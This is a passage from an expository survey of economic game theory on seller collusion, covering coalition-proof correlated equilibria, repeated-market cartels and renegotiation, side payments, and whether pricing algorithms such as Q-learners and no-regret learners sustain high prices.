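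Even when nobody forms a coalition, a seller's revenue can depend heavily on when bidders must decide whether to follow their instructions. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) studies an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If bidders see their instructions before deciding, revenue is at least the second-highest bidder's value for the item. If they must decide beforehand, revenue can fall to 26% of that value, although no bidder gains by ignoring the instructions. A bidder that ignores them must make the same bid in every draw, and when rivals' bids vary, that bid is often too low to win or higher than necessary.

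*Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) points out that this auction is equivalent to price competition for a fixed quantity. For sellers, the result means a correlating device could cut the buyer's gain to about a quarter of its competitive level.

### Computing it

Liu and colleagues turn the search into a zero-sum game between a correlator, who picks the outcome, and a deviator, who picks a coalition and its joint action. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain. In the two-seller example, the table of gains above is this game's payoff table, and the coin toss is the correlator's best strategy.

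In larger games the table is far too big to write down, so their algorithm plays the game repeatedly:

1. The correlator picks the single outcome that would have done best against all the deviator's past choices, after adding some random noise to the scores.
2. The deviator picks the coalition and joint action that would have gained most against the correlator's past choices, also with noise.
3. After many rounds, the correlator's choices, each weighted by how often it occurred, form an approximate MASE.

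The noise prevents either side from switching too abruptly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm for 10,000 rounds on the pricing game's payoffs and compared it with four standard learning algorithms, which ended with both players choosing low, for a total of 0.4. In larger, randomly generated games, pairs of players could more easily upset the outcomes of standard learning as the number of players grew.

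Computing a MASE is NP-hard even if players can deviate only on their own. There are fast methods for finding a lottery that no single player gains by ignoring, but a MASE must make deviation as unattractive as possible, which can mean making the deviating player lose. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a coin toss that decides who gives way earns each player 4.5 on average. A player that ignores the coin would earn 4 by always giving way and 3.5 by never doing so, and would therefore lose at least 0.5. Finding the lottery with the largest such loss can be as hard as dividing indivisible goods so that the worst-off person does as well as possible.

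The difficulty of the computation depends on which players affect whose payoffs. This can be represented by a graph with a point for each player and a link between any two players who influence the same player's payoff. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from a tree, and ranges from 1 for a tree to n − 1 when every pair of the n players is linked. If each player has A actions, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to A^(treewidth + 1). Liu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the treewidth, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

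Petrol stations along a single road, each competing only with its immediate neighbours, have a treewidth of 2. If each has 100 possible prices, the algorithm works through a million price combinations for each group of three consecutive stations. On a shopping site where every price affects every seller, the treewidth is at its maximum, and ten sellers with 100 prices each have 10²⁰ combinations. The number of coalitions also multiplies the work, so large markets are manageable only if the list of possible coalitions is short.

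These are worst cases, and many markets have a structure that makes the problem easier. The whole-number market needed only one probability for each price, because the sellers are identical and only the lowest price matters to buyers. The difficulty also does little to protect buyers, because sellers who want to collude don't need a MASE. They can look for the monopoly price instead, which is usually much easier to find.

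### Other ways to count a coalition's gain

A later version of the paper also considers measures other than the average. If the measure is a coalition's total gain, the two sellers both price high a fifth of the time and toss the coin otherwise, which raises their average profit slightly, to 0.52.

Another variant counts only the gain of the member who benefits most. Together, the two sellers can give either one the maximum profit of 1 if that seller prices low while the other prices high. A seller that now earns u can therefore gain 1 − u, so the most stable outcome is the one that gives the worse-off seller the highest profit. That outcome is "both high", where the largest gain is 0.4. The same reasoning applies to any market of identical sellers that can all act together, so in those markets this variant always selects an outcome with the full monopoly profit.

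Counting the gain of the member who benefits least is closest to strong equilibrium, in which a coalition deviates only if every member gains. In the pricing game, this measure again leads to the coin toss. In general, Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the best lottery is NP-hard, including in games with few possible outcomes and a treewidth of only 2, where a linear program can find an ordinary MASE quickly.

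### How much profit a little tolerance allows

Liu and colleagues define a lottery's exploitability as the most that any single player could gain by ignoring it. For each level of exploitability ε, they calculate the highest total payoff the players can reach, and they call this curve the exploitability welfare frontier. When the players are sellers, "welfare" means their joint profit, so the frontier gives the highest joint profit they can reach if each overlooks gains of up to ε.

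| Gain that each seller overlooks | Highest joint profit in the pricing game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 |

The curve is concave, so profit rises fastest with the first small increase in tolerance. If each seller ignores a gain of 0.01 (5% of its Nash profit), joint profit can rise by 15%.

The initial rise can be much steeper. Suppose a seller that prices high while its rival prices low earns 0.19 instead of nothing. It could gain only 0.01 by also pricing low, but if it keeps its price high, joint profit is 1.19 instead of 0.4. Sellers could plausibly tolerate such a small loss, since the programs in Frick's simulations sometimes passed up price cuts worth hundredths of a percent. A regulator that found each seller to be within 1% of its best response couldn't conclude that prices were close to competitive.

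A variant of the MASE algorithm can compute the frontier by considering only single players and the coalition of all players. Giving more weight to single players lowers exploitability, and giving more to the full coalition raises joint profit.

### Who could play the correlator

A device that only makes recommendations wouldn't keep the two sellers at their MASE, because each earns 0.5 on average by obeying the coin toss but would earn 0.6 by always pricing low.

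Learning programs can correlate their prices without a coordinating device, because they react to the same history. But *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) cites results that no-regret learning, which drives a player's average regret to zero, leads to arrangements that no player gains by abandoning alone. The coin toss isn't such an arrangement, so something else would have to keep the sellers following it.

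A mediator that sets prices on the sellers' behalf has more power. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study mediators that players may, but need not, authorize to act for them. Suppose a mediator charges the high price for both sellers if both sign up, and the low price for a seller that signs up alone. If B has signed up, A earns 0.6 by joining and at most 0.2 by staying out. Once both have joined, the pair can't raise its total either. The mediator therefore gives the pricing game a strong equilibrium, which it previously lacked, in which both sellers charge the cartel price.

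In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz use such mediators to reach fair and efficient outcomes that coalitions have no reason to leave. The agents being routed are players, unlike the buyers in the pricing game.

Businesses have already played a similar role. The European Commission prosecuted AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, for helping industrial cartels by passing on sensitive information and recommending prices and market allocations. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand before its client firms do and wants to maximize their joint profit. The firms compete repeatedly, so fear of losing future profits can deter them from undercutting one another.

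Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high. In the basic model, the intermediary's best policy is therefore to reveal demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise to reveal only that demand is above the cutoff. For example, suppose buyers take s − p units at price p, where s is the level of demand, so the monopoly price is s/2. If the cutoff is 0.8 and s averages 1 above it, the intermediary recommends a price of 0.5 whenever s is above 0.8. Buyers then pay 0.5 even when s is just above 0.8 and the monopoly price is about 0.4. Hiding information makes undercutting less attractive, so sellers avoid a price cut that would have benefited buyers.

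Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if firms decide independently whether to buy the software, its vendor may instead want to maximize the difference in profit between users and non-users. They also find that when demand is linear and its level uncertain, an intermediary serving consumers would reveal only whether demand was above or below a cutoff. News that demand was high would set off a price war.

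## Repeated markets, punishment and side payments

In a Cournot market that opens only once, a cartel breaks down unless something enforces its agreement. But most sellers compete repeatedly, and the prospect of losing later profits can keep them in a cartel. Buyers can therefore infer little about a repeated market from coalition-proofness in a single round.

### How patient sellers must be

Suppose the Cournot market with n sellers repeats forever. Each seller produces an equal share of the monopoly output as long as everyone else does. If anyone produces more, all of them return to their Nash outputs permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round.

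Each member earns 1/(4n) per round in the cartel, (n + 1)²/(16n²) in a round when it alone cheats, and 1/(n + 1)² in every round after that. With ten sellers, these amounts are 0.025, 0.076 and 0.008. Cheating gains a seller 0.051 once and costs it 0.017 in each later round, a loss worth 0.017 × δ/(1 − δ) today. For any n, the loss outweighs the gain if

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

The threshold is 0.53 for two sellers, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred.

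Patient sellers can sustain many prices besides the monopoly price. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest that the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimum can be the average payoffs in an equilibrium of the repeated game. With more than two players, the theorem needs an extra condition, which this market meets. The threats in that equilibrium are credible in the sense that no single player would gain by failing to carry them out.

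Cournot sellers can force a rival's profit down to zero by flooding the market, so they can sustain any price between 0 and 1, including prices so high that almost nobody buys. The price of anarchy therefore has no upper limit, even if total welfare includes buyers' surplus.

### What faster repricing changes

If money earns interest at rate r and rivals take time Δ to respond to cheating, the discount factor is e^(−rΔ). At 5% a year, ten sellers could hold the monopoly price even if each took more than five years to respond. If sellers responded within a day, the formula would allow a cartel of about 29,000, so impatience can't be what stops most cartels.

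Online sellers respond quickly, but at different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that each changed prices at its own regular interval. The faster firms appeared to follow automatic rules based on rivals' prices. In the published version, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that simple rules of this kind can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, where firms don't punish one another for past behaviour.

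But speed helps a cartel only if its members can see one another cheat. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two Cournot sellers who can't observe each other's output and see only a market price subject to random shocks. If information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the sellers can adjust their output quickly enough, collusion is impossible, even if they can pay each other. In one example, the sellers can't sustain collusion even though they could easily tell from the price whether they were colluding.

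A seller who reconsiders every hour has only an hour's noisy data on which to decide whether to start a price war. If sellers start price wars readily enough to deter cheating, they will often start them by mistake, and these mistakes use up the gains from collusion. Judging two hours of data together would be more accurate, but sellers would see the first hour's price and adjust their output before the second hour was over. The price also depends only on total output, so it doesn't reveal who cheated. Collusive profits are highest when sellers respond at some intermediate speed.

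Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate this with the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid. Its members first agreed on a target price, but the agreement failed, and they could only accuse one another of causing the low prices. They then had a trade association collect monthly output figures from each firm, and a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The new system was slower, but it showed which firm had cheated.

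### Punishments that sellers would rather call off

A grim trigger punishes every seller, including those who kept to the agreement. After someone cheats, all the sellers would gain by forgiving the cheater and restoring the high price. But if they expect to do so, the threat of punishment won't deter cheating.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice. In each round, they earn 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and 1 each if both choose C. A player who chooses B against A earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing, and all other combinations earn both players nothing. Suppose they agree to choose A first, then B if both complied or C if someone cheated. A cheater would gain 1 in the first round but lose 2 in the second, so both comply and earn 4 and then 3. But if they can talk again before the second round,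 they will choose B whatever happened in the first. Without the threat of C, they can't sustain A in the first round, so being able to talk again lowers their earnings to 3 in each round.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the play it prescribes after one history is never better for every player than the play it prescribes after another. The grim trigger fails this test, but other punishments pass. With two Cournot sellers, the monopoly price can be sustained as long as each seller gets more than a ninth of the profit. A stronger test also rules out an equilibrium if, after some history, every player would prefer a different weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The monopoly price can still be sustained under this test if each seller's share is between a quarter and three quarters.

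A simple plan that passes both tests makes a cheater sit out one round while its rival sells the monopoly quantity. The two then go back to sharing the market equally.

- In a normal round, each seller earns 0.125. Cheating raises this to 0.141 but means earning nothing in the next round.
- A seller that should be sitting out could earn 0.0625 by producing anyway, but it would then have to sit out the following round too and lose 0.125. It obeys if δ is at least 0.5.
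- The other seller earns 0.25 during the punishment instead of 0.125, so it has no wish to forgive.

This plan requires slightly less patience than the grim trigger. It is also worse for buyers, because the price stays at 0.5 even during the punishment.

Renegotiation-proof punishments are harder to arrange when sellers compete on price. If the punisher charges a fixed price, the cheater can undercut it slightly and take the whole market, so the punisher must choose its price at random. Farrell and Maskin find that the monopoly price can pass the weak test if each of two firms gets almost a third of the profit, but that no equilibrium passes the strong test when the firms are very patient. They also cite Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's model of dynamic price-setting, in which an equilibrium passes the strong test and the firms share the monopoly profit.

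Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same weak condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989). They also proposed a stronger condition that some set of equilibria always satisfies, whereas sometimes no set satisfies Farrell and Maskin's stronger condition.

Larger cartels need harsher punishments. With ten equal sellers, a cheater that is supposed to sit out as punishment could earn 0.0625 by producing anyway, more than its cartel share of 0.025. To prevent this, the other nine would have to produce at least 0.684 in total. The price would fall to 0.316 and each of the nine would earn about 0.024, so all ten would gain by forgiving the cheater. The cartel can avoid this by giving one of the nine extra output during the punishment. That seller would then object to forgiveness, and one objector is enough to pass the weak test. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their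 tests suit three or more players, since smaller groups could also renegotiate among themselves.

### Coalitions that can deviate in any round

The April 2026 version of the paper by Ali and Liu considers groups of every size. A plan specifies what everyone does after every possible history. A coalition can change its members' actions in the current round, but it can't commit them to anything later. It deviates from an outcome after history h if it can reach some a′ for which every member i has

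(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ(h, a′) > Uᵢ(h).

Here vᵢ(a′) is the payoff in the current round, Uᵢ(h) is the average payoff from following the plan, and Uᵢ(h, a′) is the average payoff that the plan gives i after the deviation. The plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition can gain in this way after any history, including histories in which someone has already deviated.

Their first example concerns three people choosing roommates, where only two can share a room.

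| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If Ann, Bella and Carol choose roommates only once, no arrangement is stable, for the same reason as in the partner game of Einy and Peleg. When Ann and Bella live together, for example, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing a room instead. But suppose they choose again every month, and everyone expects that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol will live together from the next month on. By leaving, Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 every month after that, instead of 2 every month. She stays if 3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2, that is, if δ is at least 1/2. The same kind of threat protects the new arrangement, because if Ann then leaves Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol will live together and leave Ann alone.

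Carol also wanted the original deviation, but the plan doesn't need to deter her, because a coalition needs every member's consent and deterring one member is enough. Ali and Liu's general method assigns each coalition a scapegoat, whom the others punish as though that member had acted alone. If two cartel members consider overproducing together, the scapegoat refuses because it alone would be punished. A group that wants to call off a punishment also has a scapegoat, so the same method keeps punishments credible.

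Ali and Liu prove that this method works for almost any feasible outcome in which every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, as long as the players are patient and no two have completely aligned interests. Two players' interests are completely aligned when one's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. Two firms that share their profits in fixed proportions are an example, as are two programs working for the same owner. No punishment can hurt one without hurting the other, so in this model they amount to one player.

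Separate Cournot sellers don't have completely aligned interests, because one can sell more while another sells less. Requiring that no coalition can gain therefore hardly shrinks the set of sustainable prices. Ali and Liu show that, as players become very patient, the same payoffs can be supported under a coalition-proof version, in which a coalition must also account for its own members breaking away in the same round.

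Their method depends on treating sellers differently. If a plan always prescribes the same action for all sellers, they gain and lose together, so they would jointly abandon any punishment. Ali and Liu prove that a symmetric plan can pass only if the best symmetric outcome is already stable against coalitions in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma and most oligopolies that outcome isn't stable, so the grim trigger fails. But this doesn't help buyers, since a plan to charge the competitive price forever fails too. In the two-seller pricing game, the pair could charge the high price for a round, gain 0.4 each, and lose nothing afterwards.

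### Payments in the open and payments in secret

Ali and Liu find that public side payments weaken coalitions. If everyone can see who paid whom, the choice of scapegoat under the plan can depend on those payments.

In their example, a firm buys up to 10 units per round from two suppliers with no costs, and each unit is worth $1 to the firm. In a single round, the core gives the firm the whole $10, because it and either supplier can do without the other. In the repeated market, suppose δ is 2/3 and the plan gives the firm $4 and each supplier $3. If the firm makes a separate deal with one supplier, the response depends on its terms:

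- If the firm keeps $4 or more, everyone moves to the core outcome for good. The supplier gets at most $6 once and nothing afterwards, an average of $2 per round, so it refuses.
- If the firm keeps less than $4, nothing changes afterwards. The firm has lost money, so it refuses.

If the other supplier can see that a deal took place but not its terms, the plan can no longer depend on how the pair divided the money. Suppose any deal sends everyone to the core outcome. The firm can then give its partner the entire $10 this round and collect $10 in every later round. The supplier's average is $3.33 and the firm's is $6.67, so both gain. Other responses also fail, because Ali and Liu prove that a coalition whose members can pay one another secretly always gets at least the total it could secure as a single player, however patient everyone is. Each firm-supplier pair must therefore get $10 in total,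 which is possible only if the firm keeps everything.

### Open wages and private wages

Ali and Liu apply these results to firms that compete for workers. If everyone can see past wages, patient players can sustain any feasible division in which each does better than it would alone. Workers can hold out for high pay by refusing tempting offers, because accepting one would end the arrangement. Firms can also agree not to poach one another's staff, because poaching would set off a salary war. If only the employer and employee know the wage, neither scheme can be sustained and only core outcomes remain.

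For identical workers, the core wage lies between what the last worker hired adds to total value and what one more worker would add. Consider two markets with three workers each:

| What each worker adds | A fourth would add | Private wage | Left for firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 7 | 7 to 8 | 3 to 6 |
| 10, 6, 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 12 to 15 |

Firms have more to gain from transparency in the first market, where private wages already give workers most of the value, while workers have more to gain in the second. But under the theorem, either side can collude in both markets once wages are public, so workers benefit from transparency only if they are the side that organises.

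### When the buyers are players

If the ten Cournot sellers are the only players, secret payments can't restore competition. If all the sellers can pay one another without affecting their later behavior, the group could act as a single player and secure the full monopoly profit of 0.25. Every perfect coalitional equilibrium must then give the group that amount, so the price must be 0.5 in every round, including during punishments.

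The two-seller plan in which a cheater sits out one round meets this condition, but no plan does with four or more sellers. Total output under a plan that met the condition would always be 0.5, so a seller could earn at least 0.0625, a quarter of the monopoly profit, by ignoring the plan. Paying four sellers this minimum would use up the whole monopoly profit, leaving nothing to take away from a cheater. Sellers would abandon any other price for the monopoly price, but they couldn't sustain that price either, so the theory can't be used to predict what buyers pay.

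If buyers are players too, secret payments can protect them. If any one seller and all the buyers can agree on a confidential discount, that group is guaranteed the full surplus of 0.5 that it could create by itself. This restores the core outcome, in which buyers get the entire surplus. The sellers' group also loses its guarantee if buyers can refuse to buy, because it can't earn anything without them.

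Protection against collusion depends on who can make private deals. Private deals between a seller and its customers undermine a cartel, but if all the sellers can pay one another privately, the monopoly price is the only stable price.

### Public prices and private channels

Posted online prices are closest to the case of public payments, since anyone can see what a shop charges and respond to a cut. A seller may still benefit from cutting its price when rivals aren't monitoring it. Conjeaud and colleagues quote a repricing service that advises shops to schedule their most aggressive price changes outside rivals' business hours. That advantage disappears if the rivals' programs monitor prices continuously.

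Negotiated prices fit the secret case better. A manufacturer that buys parts under a confidential contract can offer one supplier a larger order in return for a discount, and so could a program that negotiates for many shoppers. Ali and Liu assume that rivals see the deal but not its terms. In these negotiations, rivals may not learn that a deal took place at all. Personalised discounts could have a similar effect in consumer markets if rivals' programs can't obtain them by posing as customers.

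Hidden prices also make private communication among sellers more valuable. Awaya and Krishna (2014), in *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, study firms that can see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales. For a given discount factor, they identify conditions under which firms that communicate can earn close to the monopoly profit, while firms that don't communicate always fall well short of it. Firms that can see one another's sales may need less communication. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, find that punishing all firms alike can't sustain any collusion in a class of these markets, so they study a punishment that treats firms differently. They note that members of the lysine and vitamin cartels could see one another's sales.

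A program that only sets prices can't send a rival money, but it can raise its price and let the rival take some of its customers. Rivals can see this, so it counts as a public payment. Secret payments require something more, such as a side contract between the owners, or agents that can send messages and transfer funds.

Renegotiation also requires a way to communicate. If a program follows a fixed rule to punish price cuts and can't receive messages, its rival can't negotiate an end to the punishment. A grim trigger that managers would call off may therefore be credible when a program carries it out, as long as the program's owner doesn't intervene. Agents that can communicate with one another might be able to renegotiate, which would bring back the problem in Ray's example.

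Petrol markets show that the way prices are published can affect collusion. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time, once a day, so that drivers can compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies have found higher prices and tacit collusion since then. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at any time, and transparency increased competition there. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, programs that updated at different times still colluded if they could see the rival's current price. Collusion largely disappeared if they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms give sellers' programs such averages instead of current prices, and that regulators restrict the automated collection of rivals' prices, which would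 still let shoppers compare offers.

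## Learning algorithms that raise prices and learning rules that do not

Someone has to design a grim trigger or a scheme that makes a cheater sit out a round, but a learning program might learn to punish cheaters by trial and error. Economists have tested this possibility mostly with Q-learning.

A Q-learning program's table of estimates has a row for each situation and a column for each price, and the estimates include later profits as well as the current one. After charging a price, the program replaces the old estimate Q in the matching cell with

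(1 − α)Q + α(π + δV).

Here π is the profit it has just made, V is the highest estimate in the row for the situation it now faces, δ is the weight on future profit, and α is the learning rate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It also tries prices at random, often at first and then less and less. It needs no prior knowledge of demand or of its rival. Learning is slow because each round changes only one cell.

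### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs compete in a market with slightly different products. A unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged roughly twice the competitive markup. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's two prices, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

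The programs nearly always settled on prices above the competitive level. Profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint monopoly profit, averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the settings.

To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it set its own prices again. The other program responded by cutting its price too. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 however deep the first cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

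Profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Poorer training may explain part of the fall, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and his co-authors gave the programs more time to explore, profit gain with three sellers rose to about 0.75.

### Punishment or failure to learn

Calvano and colleagues read these price wars as tacit collusion. In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each program's prices were a best reply to the other's, and the average loss from replying imperfectly was only 0.2%. Profit gains were small when the programs had no memory or cared little about the future. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, and the coarse price grid alone could produce up to 0.12 of that.

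Others doubt that the programs learned to collude. Arnoud den Boer and co-authors examined the same algorithm in 2022 and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that it systematically learns collusive strategies (quoted in Hartline, Long and Zhang, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024). Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that programs that explore too little can get stuck at a high price early. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came close to the competitive level.

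Later experiments support parts of both accounts. Frick's programs learned effective punishments in some runs but not in others. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, trained two more modern types of learning program on a market resembling airline tickets, where sellers must clear a fixed stock before a deadline. Nobody can punish a price cut after the last round, so undercutting is profitable in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn, so ideal players wouldn't collude. The programs did collude, and they answered price cuts with price cuts, so imperfect learning and punishment can occur together.

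A price war can deter undercutting as long as the rival has learned that undercutting triggers one. It need not be a credible threat, meaning a punishment that is in the punisher's own interest to carry out. The programs in the 2020 experiment started price wars, but they very rarely played a best reply in every possible situation, including those that never came up in normal play. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang's *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found no credible threats among its trained programs.

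### Firms that choose how to learn

At the midpoint of the 2020 settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 24 years for a shop that reprices every 15 minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a rival program that had trained against a different opponent.

Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they held up against a rival that exploits them. Each firm then picks one of ten combinations of starting policy type and learning rate to use in the market. The researchers compared profits after 10,000 rounds, or about three and a half months of repricing every 15 minutes.

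When both firms had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose the fastest learning rate and collusive policies that are easy to exploit. Their profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another equilibrium, where firms randomize over several choices, profits were about 50% of the way. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80%.

These results depend on the firms' costs. When both firms had a cost of 0.8, they started from policies that had colluded little in training in the pure equilibrium. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion didn't last, because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. In the 2020 experiment, profit gain was still 0.76 when one firm's cost was half the other's, but those programs had identical settings and had learned together.

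Carissimo and colleagues, who counted the profit lost to experimenting, found prices close to competitive when designers chose their algorithms' settings independently. Luo assumes that training is free and that firms know each other's costs, both of which make collusion more likely. On the 2026 evidence, independent firms could plausibly end up colluding if they are similar and have trained their programs well, but the risk looks much smaller when their costs differ.

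### Two kinds of regret

Some computer scientists would set aside the reason for a high price and look at the profit each seller missed. Suppose a seller charged prices p₁ to p_T over T rounds while its rivals charged r₁ to r_T, and let u(p, r) be its profit. Its external regret is its average gain from the best single price:

max over p of (1/T) Σ [u(p, rₜ) − u(pₜ, rₜ)].

Its internal regret, also known as swap regret or calibrated regret, is its average gain from the best replacement rule σ, which swaps each price for some other price wherever it occurred:

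max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ), rₜ) − u(pₜ, rₜ)].

A replacement rule can map every price to a single price, so internal regret is never smaller than external regret. Both measures hold rivals' prices fixed, so they leave out any price war that a cut would have started. In the two-seller pricing game, if both sellers always charge the high price, each has a regret of 0.4 per round by either measure, whether it kept its price high to avoid retaliation or because it never tried undercutting.

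Some algorithms drive a seller's average internal regret to zero whatever its rivals do. If every seller uses one, prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the market played once. This is a lottery that assigns each seller a price, where no seller gains by deviating after seeing its own. In the pricing game, the only such equilibrium is for both sellers to charge low prices. The two would gain by raising their prices together, but neither algorithm can act on a joint gain.

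Having no external regret is a weaker safeguard. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that sellers with no external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. Their proof uses a market with zero costs in which every buyer buys from one of two sellers. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p − r)) of the buyers. The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1.

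The construction mixes a high price with a much higher one. For example, suppose both sellers charge 4 in five rounds out of six and 20 in the sixth. Each earns 3.33 per round on average. The best single price against this pattern, 17.2, earns only 2.70 because it attracts most buyers in every sixth round but almost none in the others. So neither seller has external regret, but both have internal regret, because charging 17.2 whenever it charged 20, and keeping its other prices the same, would have earned either seller an extra 1.04 per round.

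Two programs could keep to such a pattern if each followed it as long as the other did and switched to a standard no-regret algorithm otherwise. It is hard to see how they would share the pattern unless someone designed them together. Nisan and Zerah also ran two standard external-regret algorithms in the market from the 2020 experiment, and both settled at the competitive price.

### Learners that drop losing prices

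Those standard algorithms all stop using prices that keep doing worse than another price. Nisan and Zerah formalize this property. A price p is δ-dominated by another price p′ if p has done at least as well as p′ in no more than a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε above zero, there is a δ above zero such that in the long run it charges δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of rounds.

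Two such learners can't keep prices high in this kind of market. The argument is by elimination. In the zero-cost market, for example, suppose the highest available price is 20.

1. A seller's best reply to 20 is 17.2, and its best reply to anything lower is lower still. Any price above 17.2 therefore earns less than 17.2 in every round, and both programs all but stop charging such prices.
2. The rival now almost never charges more than 17.2, and the best reply to 17.2 is 14.6. Prices above 14.6 lose to 14.6 in nearly every round. The early rounds shrink to a negligible part of the record, so the programs drop these prices too.
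3. The ceiling keeps falling, to 12.2, then 10.0, and so on. The same reasoning pushes up the floor, from 0 to 1.28 and then 1.67. The two meet at 2.

Nisan and Zerah prove that when two identical sellers choose from a finite list of prices, the process eventually ends and leaves only prices within two price steps of the competitive one. The result also covers markets where buyers can choose to buy nothing.

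All internal-regret minimisers are domination-avoiding. So are mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose average past profit is clearly worse than another's. A learner with memory can also be domination-avoiding, for example if it runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each recent pair of prices.

Q-learning doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its estimates include future profit. A Q-learning program can keep charging a price even when a lower one would earn more in each round taken alone, because it has learned that a cut leads to low profits later. The theorem therefore excludes patient programs, which are the ones that a price war can deter from cutting prices.

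It also gives less protection in other markets. In the Cournot market with three or more sellers, elimination removes outputs above 0.5 in the first step and then stops, because any output from 0 to 0.5 is a best reply to something the rivals might still do. The cartel's outputs therefore survive along with the competitive ones. Internal-regret minimisers would still reach the Nash outputs, because this market has no other correlated equilibrium.

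### When only one seller follows the rule

These results hold only if every seller uses a suitable algorithm. If only one of two sellers does, prices can stay high, as in the opening section's example of a no-regret learner whose rival picks prices at random. That example comes from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues. In their market, a buyer purchases one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, and sellers have no costs, so the competitive price is almost zero.

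Suppose the random pricer draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random pricer sells whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays an average of 0.375, and neither seller has threatened the other.

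A better choice of probabilities raises the price further. Suppose the random pricer charges at least p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. The learner then earns c at any price in that range, and a slight change in the probabilities is enough to make it charge 1. The random pricer undercuts it most of the time and earns c · ln(1/c). This is largest when c is 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37. The buyer therefore pays about 0.74, which matches the numerical results in the paper.

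Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that even without such finely tuned odds, prices stay at a constant fraction of the monopoly price if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random. The learner also profits. If its rival earns an average of c per round, the rival must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half of the sales in those rounds, so a no-regret learner must earn at least about c²/8 per round.

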